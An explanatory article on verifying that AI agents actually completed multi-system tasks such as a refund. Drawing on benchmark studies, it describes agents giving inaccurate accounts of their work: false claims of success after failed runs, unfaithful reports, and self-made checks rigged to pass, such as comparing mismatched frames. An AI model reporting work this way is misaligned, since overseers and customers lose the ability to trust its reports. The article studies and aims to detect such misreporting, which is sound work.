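# How to define and verify task completion for AI agents that act across several systems

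## What happens when an agent's task crosses several systems

An AI agent is a language model that acts on software or on the world, together with the program that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which can explain how to ask for a refund, an agent can issue one. People already use agents in customer service, office software and business operations, and a single task often involves several systems run by different organisations. Verifying task completion means using evidence from those systems to establish that the requested changes exist and are correct. The agent's final message is not reliable evidence, because a model can write "done" even when the changes haven't been made.

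The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the *harness*, supplies it with context, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness and the environment as separate parts of one configured system, which is useful here because any of them can cause a failure. An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that name an operation and its arguments, such as "refund", a payment identifier and an amount. The service that receives the call can check who is calling, reject arguments of the wrong form, log the request and send data back.

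### One refund, four systems

In a hypothetical example, a customer of an online shop has sent back an item and wants her $245 refunded. The shop's agent has four things to do. It marks the order as returned and closes it in the order record. It asks the payment provider, an outside company, to send $245 back to the customer's card. It posts the refund to the accounting ledger, and it emails the customer about it.

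Each of these systems is the *system of record* for some fact, meaning that its data is authoritative for that fact. The order record determines whether the order is open. The provider's data determines whether a refund exists, for how much and in what state. If the ledger has a line for a $245 refund and the provider has no such refund, the ledger is wrong. The provider's data can't establish whether the money has arrived, because that depends on the customer's bank account, which the shop cannot query. The shop can give her a reference number to take to her bank, but the usual card reference can take up to seven business days to become available, according to Stripe's documentation, *Refund and cancel payments*.

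An *effect* is what an action changes in a system or sends to the outside world. Here the effects are the closed order, the refund, the ledger entry and the email. An *acknowledgement* is a system's reply to a request, and it may confirm only that the request was received. In HTTP, the protocol that most such requests travel over, a reply with status 202 means that the server has accepted the request, which may still fail. *202 Accepted*, a short guide to the code, points out that HTTP has no standard way to report the outcome later. The service therefore has to offer a status page or send a message, and someone has to check it.

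Stripe sends its own refund email only if the original charge belongs to a stored customer, that customer has an email address on file, and the shop has turned on refund emails. An agent that leaves the email to Stripe therefore relies on a dashboard setting, but if it always sends its own, the customer may get two.

### From attempt to verified effect

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that carry out digital work, distinguish four stages. An *attempted action* is one the agent has issued, and an *accepted call* is one the interface has acknowledged. A *committed effect* shows up in the state of the target system. A *verified effect* has also passed a check against the task's requirement. Because an action can reach one stage without reaching the next, Xu and colleagues conclude that an accepted call does not by itself establish success.

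Once the harness has sent the refund request, its log contains the payment identifier and the amount the agent requested, recorded as 24500 because Stripe takes amounts in cents. Nothing yet shows that the provider received the request. The provider may also refuse it, for instance because the refunds on a charge cannot total more than the charge. If no reply comes back, the shop cannot tell from that alone whether the refund exists.

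When the provider accepts the refund request, it returns an identifier and a status. The shop then knows that the provider has recorded the request, but not that money has moved. Wix's guide to tracking refunds, *Flow*, gives "pending" as the typical first status for a refund that a program creates. Stripe keeps a card refund pending when the shop's balance cannot cover it, and the refund fails if the shortfall lasts too long.

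A system can even report success for work it did only partly or not at all. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes compound operations where a service applies only some of the changes but still returns HTTP 200, the ordinary code for success. *RECEIPT* (2026) studies a similar problem in command-line programs, and distinguishes what the process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. It uses the term *false return* for a call that returns status 0, the conventional signal of success, although the process never performed the requested action.

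When the provider's data show the refund as succeeded, the effect counts as committed at the provider. It may still be the wrong effect, because the provider would also accept a refund of $24.50 instead of $245, or one on another customer's payment. The refund may also fail later. Stripe expects the customer to see the credit roughly 5 to 10 business days after the request. If her bank cannot process it, for example because she has closed the account, the bank sends the money back, which can take up to 30 days. The status then changes to failed, the $245 returns to the shop's balance, and the shop has to find another way to pay her.

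A query can also miss an effect that already exists. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on six simulated services with realistic quirks. In the mail service, the search of sent messages runs 120 seconds behind, so an agent that searches too early won't find an email that was already sent and may send it again.

Verification compares what the provider now stores with what the task required. Here, the task required one $245 refund on this customer's payment and no other refunds. The comparison catches a wrong amount or a wrong customer, but it covers only the properties someone listed, and only at the moment of the query. A refund on Wix can change to any status at any time.

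Each of the four effects goes through these stages at its own pace. A few minutes after the agent starts, the refund might look like this (again, an illustration):

| System | Stage reached | What the shop knows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | Verified | A fresh query shows the right order, closed as returned | Another program or an employee reopens it |
| Payment provider | Accepted | The refund has an identifier and the status "pending" | The shop's balance is short, or the bank later sends the money back |
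| Accounting ledger | Attempted | The request left; no reply has come | The entry is missing, or exists without the agent having any sign of it |
| Customer email | Committed | The sent folder holds the message | The message gives the wrong amount, or announces money that never arrives |

Suppose the agent stops at this point and writes "your refund of $245 has been processed". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses that sentence to illustrate *false success*, a claim of completion when the state of the systems shows that the task failed. In the table, the claim is unsupported but not yet shown to be false, because the refund may well go through and the ledger entry may already be there.

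### Why no single transaction covers the refund

A database can prevent half-finished work by grouping several changes into a *transaction*, so that either all of them are applied or none are. If the order record and the ledger were in the same database, the shop could close the order and post the ledger entry in a single transaction.

The payment provider is different. Protocols such as two-phase commit can run one transaction across several systems, but only if every system takes part. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks each system to prepare its change and tells them all to go ahead only when every one is ready. *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*, an essay by a long-time advocate of distributed transactions, says that developers of large applications generally don't use them and that projects that try tend to fail.

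An agent can undo an action at an outside provider only if the provider's interface allows it. Stripe lets users cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in its dashboard, so an agent that works through the programming interface cannot cancel the card refund when the ledger rejects the entry. The agent also cannot unsend the email, and Li classes sending mail as irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, explains that issued payments and sent messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

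The agent's own software can, it seems, supply only part of the missing guarantee. According to *Atomix* (2026), current orchestrators, the programs that coordinate an agent's steps, cannot settle the effects of tool calls as one transaction when faults occur. The paper proposes adapters to narrow this gap. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that give guarantees for external effects and finds that each relies on an explicit mechanism of limited scope; a local transaction or a log that the agent can replay is not enough. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points to research systems with much stronger guarantees, but these depend on cooperating infrastructure. If the provider keeps no record that would let it recognise a repeated request, the shop cannot compensate by saving its own copy of the request.

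Designers commonly use a *saga* instead. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks one long transaction into smaller ones, each of which is a proper transaction in its own system and has a compensating operation that can offset it. The ledger entry, for instance, would have a reversing entry. However, compensation is a separate action that has its own permissions and can fail in its own ways, and the systems are inconsistent with each other between steps.

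Four effects that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations. A transaction covering all four would allow only two of these, all four effects or none. Without a transaction, the other fourteen are also possible, and people notice some much sooner than others. A customer who gets the email without the money will eventually write in. A refund that never reaches the ledger may go unnoticed until somebody reconciles the accounts. Closing the order without refunding it is arguably the worst, because nobody has a reason to reopen a closed order.

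### How test environments establish what happened

Researchers who evaluate agents need a way to tell whether a task succeeded that doesn't rely on the agent's own report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the *transcript*, the complete record of a run, from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

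τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, has a second language model play the customer while the agent works on a simulated company's database. In the retail and airline tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run passes only if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer what she needed to know. The database check comes from the earlier benchmark of Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, whose example is close to the refund. A customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The run passes if the only change to the database is the return of that item, on that order, to that card, and if the agent's messages contain the two amounts she asked about. The comparison demands an identical database, so any stray change fails the run. It also requires exactly one correct outcome,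 which the designers secured by rewriting instructions and rerunning each retail task more than 40 times. For telecom tasks Barres and colleagues instead run small functions on the final state, one of which tests whether the customer's phone service is connected. Even a pass has its limits. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might issue the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still end with the right database.

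AppWorld's tasks run on simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. *Position* (2026) describes about 100 fictitious users and 750 tasks, which involve 1.8 apps on average. *ProST* (2025) reports that the evaluation runs hand-written assertions on the final state of the database, and all of them must pass. According to the benchmark comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), these assertions also check for unintended changes. Assertions can accept several correct end states, whereas an exact comparison accepts only one, but somebody has to specify what counts as damage. The agent also writes "success" or "fail" into a separate status field, so Advani could compare the agent's own verdict with the result of the assertions without interpreting its prose.

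Both benchmarks have access to every table they grade, and nothing happens in them after the run ends. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task checks that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund is marked processed. In a simulation that can be enough, because no bank sends the money back three weeks later. The shop has no annotated final state to compare with, and it can see only the provider data that the interface exposes.

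A check that spans several systems can still rely on evidence other than the agent's own report. Engineers at Salesforce advise anyone confirming a refund to inspect the billing system rather than reread the chat, and to check whether anything changed that should not have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lets a worker's own report move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready" and requires evidence observed by something other than the worker for completion. For the $245 refund, that leaves open what the evidence must show about the order, the payment, the ledger and the email, who must produce it, and when, before anyone may call the refund complete.

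## Why an agent's statement that it succeeded is not enough

The easiest evidence to get about the $245 refund is the agent's own closing message, which arrives immediately and covers all four effects in a sentence or two. Whether the shop can act on it depends on how often agents report success after a failed run. In several studies from 2026, the share of success claims that were true ranged from about a third in some settings to nearly all in others.

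### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani took 9,876 runs of τ²-bench from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had graded 8,146 of the runs as successes and 1,730 as failures. An agent can falsely claim success only in a failed run, so the remaining question was how the agent ended those 1,730 conversations.

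The closing messages of failed runs were sorted using two lists of phrases. One list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The other contained admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A message that matched only the completion list counted as a false success, one that matched only the admission list counted as an honest failure, and one that matched both or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous cases (21%). The method is crude, since "has been" also appears in many sentences that don't claim completion, but a human reader who checked 200 of the labelled runs, excluding ambiguous ones, agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

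The overall figure of 36% combines very different rates for different kinds of task. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47 or 48% in retail (the paper prints both figures), but only 3% in telecom, which is 15 runs out of 442. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the company's records, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can see whether her phone works again. Advani hypothesizes that having a second party who can check the result prevents false claims, but does not claim to have shown this, because τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind and telecom may differ from the others in further ways.

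The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the requested action must have worked, without checking. Because these are shares of failures, a model that seldom fails can have a high share and still make few false claims.

AppWorld's status field allowed a cleaner count than the phrase lists. Advani excluded the two agent designs, out of four, that write "success" whenever they finish, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to what an agent would do today.

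### What a claim is worth

The shop faces the problem from the other side. It doesn't know which runs failed. It sees a claim of success and wants the probability that the claim is true. Let *s* be the share of all runs that succeed and *f* the share of failed runs that claim success. If every successful run also claims success, that probability is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

In the airline tasks, 1,404 of 1,797 runs succeeded (78%). Of the 393 failures, about 177 (45%) claimed success. That makes 1,404 true claims and 177 false ones, so a claim of success is true about 89% of the time. Knowing that the agent claimed success therefore raises the estimated chance of success from 78% to 89%, which roughly halves the estimated chance of failure. In retail, a claim is true 88% of the time. In telecom, 3,608 of 4,050 runs succeeded (89%) and only 15 failures claimed success, so a claim is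 true 99.6% of the time.

Assuming that every successful run says it succeeded can make agents' claims look more reliable than they are. If some successful runs end without a clear statement, there are fewer true claims but the same number of false ones. Treating the ambiguous failures as claims of success also lowers the airline figure, to 85%. Claims can be much less reliable when most runs fail, as they did for the old AppWorld agents. In the two designs that Advani kept, 2,014 runs wrote "success" but 1,425 of them had failed, so the claim was true only 29% of the time.

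Errors add up when several tasks build on each other. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that one agent refunds the customer, a second restocks the item, a third corrects the salesperson's commission and a fourth files the month's figures, each relying on the previous agent's claim. Suppose also that the errors are statistically independent, so one false claim makes the others neither more nor less likely to be false. The probability that all four claims are true is then 0.888⁴, or about 62%, at the airline rate and 98% at the telecom rate.

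The errors are probably not fully independent, because a wrong order number at the start could spoil all four tasks. Even so, if each of the four claims is 89% reliable, the probability that all are true must lie between 55%, if no two errors ever coincide, and 89%, if they always do. This calculation applies to four separate tasks, because τ²-bench grades whole tasks. For the four effects of a single refund, the airline figure would stay at 89%.

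### How an agent comes to claim what did not happen

An agent knows outside systems only through their replies to its calls, and a genuine reply can still concern something other than what the user asked for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found many cases of this in 435 work reports drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The study compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it, and 100 of those reports had more than one such claim.

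Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the user's pull request (a proposal to merge changes) tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but it relied on a health result from the previous version. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it found an older refund to the same customer, read the status "succeeded" and reported the new refund as done.

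The 37% isn't a rate of failed tasks, because a report can misstate a count or a cause even when the work is fine. The sessions come from developers of public repositories who had agreed to logging. The challenged claims are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody noticed, and in the shop the customer may not notice an error for weeks.

Agents that check their work often check it against a test they made up. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran several models in several harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work whose grading tests the agents cannot see. They read all 45 failed runs of the model Kimi K3 in the harness openJiuwen. Of those runs, 35 ended in a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified each requirement.

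In one task, an agent had to design a game console chip whose simulated video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. It fixed real faults until only a small mismatch remained. Then it compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output instead, and the mismatch fell to zero. The agent claimed pixel-perfect output in its final report, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same AI model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

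Reminding the agent to check again did little. Before a run ends, openJiuwen asks the model to go over every requirement once more, and it did so on 54 of the 63 tasks. This prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns re-checking with the same faulty comparison. The study covers one run per task, so another set of runs might give a somewhat different count than 35. The reminder fails because it adds no evidence. If the refund agent's test is whether the provider returned an identifier, it will pass that test every time it checks.

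The agent also produces much of the evidence it cites. It chooses which command to run, which conditions to test and which lines of the output to keep. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and then reported "All clean". This established only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

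Sometimes the agent sees evidence of failure but misreads it. In three of the 35 Terminal-Bench reports, the agent noticed a discrepancy in exactly the items the grader failed, but explained it away as a bug in its own test, something it had already fixed, or behaviour that was there before.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *RUIBench*, with agents that control robots. Their 30 simulated tasks include inserting a graphics card and finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, both recent models. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex at the end of 70.9%. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues then showed a fresh model only the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.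 For Codex, this judge was the same underlying model as the agent. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

Checking each action barely reduced false claims of completion. When the robot's software reported failed grasps and placements to the agent, the share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Both conditions had 60 episodes and a success rate of 73.3%, so the drop was from 14 of 16 failures to 13 of 16 and may well be chance. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75%, but the agents completed no more tasks. An agent can grasp and place every block correctly and still build the wrong house. Similarly, all four of the refund agent's calls can return a success code even if one was for the wrong order.

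Agents that complete a task equally often can differ widely in how reliably they report completing it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with VIGIL, an evaluation that records whether the goal state holds when an episode ends and, separately, whether the agent also reported it correctly. Across 1,000 simulated household episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but reached it and reported it correctly in only 37.1% and 17.4%. A missing report doesn't show that the task failed, since InternVL met the goal in 399 episodes but never reported in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house.

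In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65 to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. Telling the agents after each action whether the target had been too far away or the path blocked helped some models both reach the goal and report correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 percentage points in reaching the goal and 13.0 in reaching it with a correct report, but GPT-5.4 still gave false reports in more than half of its episodes. VIGIL withholds almost all feedback on purpose, whereas a refund agent gets a reply to most of its calls, so these rates won't carry over to the shop. But doing the task and reporting on it should still be separate abilities there, so an agent that gets better at making refunds could still report them inaccurately.

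### Having another model read the transcript

A common remedy is a *judge*, a language model used to assess, from the record of a run, whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) with five prompts on 295 τ²-bench runs. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

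The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the closing message, scored 0.640. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's description of the task, including the expected actions, and the best of them reached 0.632.

Confident language seems to be part of the reason. Regardless of the outcome, the judges rated runs that used completion vocabulary about 0.3 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that used admission vocabulary. It can't be the whole reason, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

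Advani reports that judges also did badly on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but that result is not very informative because the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, and both are failed runs. A perfect judge of completion would call them all incomplete and score about 0.5. The τ²-bench result is the one that matters to the shop because it measures how well judges distinguish false successes from real ones.

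The judges in that test are now old, and a newer model did well on a related task. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which picks out each checkable claim in a coding agent's report and compares it with the record of the run. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So the weak results of Advani's judges probably reflect the models and instructions used in that test as much as the limits of judges in general.

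But FaithDetector establishes only whether the record supports the claim, which is a narrower question than the shop's. The people who labelled the claims worked from the same records. If a service returns a success code for work it never did, or a bank sends the money back two weeks later, the agent's report can match the record and still be false. A checker can find such cases by querying the live systems, but not by reading the transcript alone.

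Advani's much simpler alternative to the judges is a classifier that counts words and word pairs in the transcript, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from graded runs which of them go with false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the variant. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. When it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. False successes make up about 7% of the runs in that comparison. Out of 1,000 such runs, a person would review the 100 flagged and find about 50 false successes and 50 false alarms. About 20 false successes would not be flagged.

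The classifier is good for deciding which runs a person should review first, as Advani recommends, but it is less useful as proof. A flag doesn't identify which effect is missing, and the refund may be missing even when a run isn't flagged. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding a hundred labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest variant back to 0.83, but the shop would first have to find a hundred of its own false successes some other way.

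The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld looks better but is less useful, because it measures how well the classifier separates false successes from runs in which the agent admitted failure, and the status field already separates them.

### What reports are good for

Some agents report their own success more accurately than others. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated robot tasks with three attempts at each, for a total of 75 attempts per combination of model and harness. To end an attempt, the agent calls a function with a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success, and a hidden verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts. Of its 20 failed attempts, it admitted 14, claimed success in 3, and hit a limit on time or tool calls before reporting in the other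 3. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own harness, was less accurate. It failed 38 attempts, of which it admitted 14 and claimed 13 as successes.

An agent's admission of failure is much more reliable than its claim of success. In the three set-ups for which Lyu and colleagues give detailed counts (Astra, and Opus 5 in two harnesses), the agents reported failure 42 times and were right 40 times. In Advani's totals for AppWorld, all 454 runs in which the agent wrote "fail" had failed. The shop can therefore pass a case to a person as soon as the agent admits failure. That person shouldn't assume that nothing has changed, because an agent that gives up at the ledger may already have sent the $245.

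An agent's claim of success is stronger evidence in some settings than in others. The table compares the share of runs that succeeded with the share of success claims that were true, calculated from each study's figures. An asterisk marks rows calculated on the assumption that the agent claimed success in every successful run.

| Study | Setting | Runs that succeeded | Success claims that were true |
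|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | τ²-bench telecom, eight model families | 89% | 99.6%* |
| Lyu and colleagues | CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 73% | 95% |
| Advani | τ²-bench airline, eight model families | 78% | 89%* |
| Bai and colleagues | RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 72% | 78% |
| Bai and colleagues | RUIBench, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 70% | 74% |
| Lyu and colleagues | CodeActionBench, Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 49% | 73% |
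| Li and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 in openJiuwen | 29% | 34%* |

In the RUIBench and Terminal-Bench rows, an agent's claim of success raises the probability that it succeeded by only four to six percentage points above the success rate. In telecom, the claim is almost conclusive. False claims also seem to depend on more than the model. GPT-6 Astra in Codex claimed success in 15% of its failures on CodeActionBench and in 71% on RUIBench. The first figure rests on only 20 failures, but the gap is large, and the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, their tools and the way an agent ends a run. A shop therefore can't judge the reliability of its refund agent by which model it uses. It has to check a sample of its own finished refunds against the provider's data.

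A report also makes that check easier, because the checker can use its details to find the right records. With a refund identifier, the checker can query one refund instead of searching the customer's whole payment history. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim should name the item it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and whatever remains unverified. For the $245 refund, a useful report would include the provider's identifier, the status "pending", the fact that the ledger had not replied, and the address the email went to, all of which are missing from "Your refund has been processed".

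Yang and colleagues also warn against rewarding agents just for avoiding false claims, because an agent can do that by leaving things out of its report. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program but had missed one. The corrected report should list the six updates it made and flag the one it missed. If the agent withdrew the whole claim, the report would contain no false claims, but the next person would have to find those six changes again.

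## Writing the completion condition before the agent starts

To check a report on the $245 refund, the shop needs something to compare the provider's data with. The *completion condition* is a written statement of what must be true, and what must not have changed, in each relevant system for the task to count as complete. The shop should write it before the agent does anything, because some of its lines require a value to stay as it was, and nobody can check those later without a record of the earlier value. Also, a person who writes the condition after seeing the agent's work may simply describe what the agent did.

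### From a request to a list of facts

The customer has sent the item back and asks for a refund. Because she is requesting an action, the shop first restates her request as facts that will be true once the work is done: a refund of $245 exists on the payment she made, the order is closed as returned, the ledger contains the refund, and the shop has emailed her about it. "The agent called the refund tool with the right amount" doesn't belong on this list because it is a fact about the agent, not the refund. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that when a test compares an agent's tool calls with a reference call, a match does not show that anybody authorised the action or that it produced the desired final state.

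Each fact then needs a system of record, which means deciding which systems matter. Many systems only copy data from others. For example, a support screen may show a "refunded" badge taken from the payment provider, and a sales dashboard may load order statuses overnight. Checking a copy adds little and can raise a false alarm if the copy hasn't updated yet. A copy belongs in the condition only if something acts on it before it updates, for instance if the warehouse restocks from the dashboard. A system is also easy to leave out when the request doesn't mention it. If the shop awarded loyalty points for the purchase, a refund at the payment provider won't remove them, so somebody has to decide whether the task includes the points.

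The condition also needs identifiers, such as payment P-3307, because "her last payment" may mean a different purchase by the time the agent acts. (The identifiers and amounts here are invented.) The refund has no identifier yet, because the provider assigns one when it creates the refund. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in shopping carts with a program called EffectMatch, which compares what an agent changed with what an application approved beforehand. EffectMatch recognises a new cart item by its business fields and ignores the identifier that the system assigned, but it requires existing items to keep their identifiers. The shop can likewise look for a refund of $245 on payment P-3307, whatever identifier the provider assigns to it.

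The shop also has to state the required value and the required count. "A ledger entry for $245 exists" stays true if the agent posts the entry twice, and "she has received an email" stays true if she receives three. A count without values is also inadequate because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a count of writes cannot distinguish two imports of 200 customer records that differ only in one customer's name.

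After the required facts, the shop lists what must not change, such as the customer's other orders and payments, because checking the goal alone will not reveal unwanted changes. Zhang and colleagues took four public test scenarios and added a reminder that nobody had requested. The result still passed the benchmark's own goal checks in all 12 runs.

Finally, the condition needs approval from a person or policy with authority over the facts in it. A returns policy might authorise any refund up to a set limit, while an accountant decides what a correct ledger entry looks like. Zhu and Cai distinguish whoever delegates a task from the people it affects, who need their own ways to hear about it, contest it and get a remedy. The customer asked for this refund, but the shop delegated it to the agent, so she needs a way to object if she thinks the amount is wrong.

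### The condition as a formula

Suppose that *k* systems are relevant. The completion condition *C* is

*C* = (*R*₁ ∧ *N*₁ ∧ *P*₁) ∧ (*R*₂ ∧ *N*₂ ∧ *P*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*R*ₖ ∧ *N*ₖ ∧ *P*ₖ),

where ∧ means "and". For each system *i*:

- *R*ᵢ is true if every required fact holds in that system.
- *N*ᵢ is true if every effect has occurred an allowed number of times. If effect *e* has occurred *n*ₑ times for this task, then minₑ ≤ *n*ₑ ≤ maxₑ.
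- *P*ᵢ is true if every protected fact has the same value as before the agent started.

Because "and" joins all the parts of *C*, one false part makes *C* false, so a task with three correct systems out of four is incomplete. The limits on counts can require, allow or forbid an effect. For example, setting both limits to 1 requires exactly one email to the customer. A range from 0 to 1 allows an optional effect, such as an internal note on the order, and a maximum of 0 forbids an effect.

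*P*ᵢ should normally cover only changes that this run of the agent caused. Otherwise it would keep failing in a busy shop, where employees and other programs are always editing other orders. But the ledger count should include every entry for this refund, whoever posted it, because a second entry makes the accounts just as wrong if an employee posted it. Each line therefore has to make clear whose changes it covers. The condition also needs a holding period, the time for which *C* must stay true.

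### The refund, line by line

Suppose the customer paid $257 on payment P-3307, including $12 for shipping, and the shop's policy is not to refund shipping.

| System | What must hold | A wrong outcome this line catches |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Payment P-3307 has a refund of $245.00 in US dollars with the status "succeeded" | The agent refunds $24.50, or the refund is still pending because the shop's balance is short |
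| Payment provider | P-3307 has exactly one refund | The agent also refunds the $12 for shipping |
| Order record | Order A-1042 is closed with the reason "returned" | The agent closes it as "cancelled", and the warehouse never restocks the item |
| Accounting ledger | Exactly one entry refers to this refund, and its debits and credits both come to $245 | The agent posts the entry twice, or records only one side of it |
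| Customer email | Exactly one message about the refund has gone to the address on the order, and it gives the right amount | The message goes to an old address, or both the agent and the provider send one |
| All four | This run has changed no other order, payment or ledger entry, and has sent no other message | The agent also closes the customer's second order |

The ledger line requires a balanced entry because double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as debits and credits with equal totals. A search for "$245" would find a one-sided entry, even though that entry would leave the accounts inconsistent.

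The table has no line for the money reaching the customer's account because the shop can't query her bank. The provider's status "succeeded" is the closest fact the shop can check. If the shop accepted "pending" instead, the task could count as complete within seconds, but the refund could still fail. With "succeeded", *C* may still be false when the agent has done everything it can, and the agent should make that clear in its closing message.

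### Approving a list of changes instead

In EffectMatch, the application approves a multiset of persistent changes (a collection that can contain the same item more than once) before the agent acts. After the action, the program collects the changes that actually occurred and compares the two collections. Only an exact match counts as success, so any missing, extra or repeated change is a failure.

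Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invoice. The application approves one change, from "pending" to "paid" on invoice 4711. The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after an update, which inserts a notification. The call returns success and the invoice is correct, but the database now contains two changes, and the application approved only one. For the refund, the approved multiset would contain four items, each appearing once: the order's change from open to returned, a new $245 refund on P-3307, a new ledger entry and a new email.

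Any observed change that isn't on the list is an error, so nobody has to think of every fact that needs protection, as they would with the formula. However, the comparison needs a complete record of changes. The shop can arrange this for its own order database and ledger, but not at the payment provider, where a description of the required state is more practical.

A list of changes also works better when the intermediate steps matter. Suppose the agent closes the customer's second order by mistake and then reopens it. The final state is correct, but closing the order may have cancelled a delivery or sent her a message. When only the final state matters, a description of that state works better. If an employee closes the returned order a minute before the agent gets to it, the result is right even though the agent never made that change.

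A list can count every write or only the net difference between the states before and after, and Zhang and colleagues fix this choice before the run. Two writes that cancel each other out appear only in the first kind of list. One of their experiments repeated a write in 36 runs of business tasks, and 27 of those runs still ended in the approved state. A strict count of writes would have rejected these harmless results. For the shop, it makes sense to count every payment and message, since a second email goes to a real person, but to compare only net differences for statuses, since setting an order to "returned" twice does no damage.

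### How strict the condition should be

An exact target is simple to check, but an agent can do good work and still miss it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed runs of τ-bench and found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to serve the customer. Such an alternative could satisfy a written assertion but fail the comparison with the expected database.

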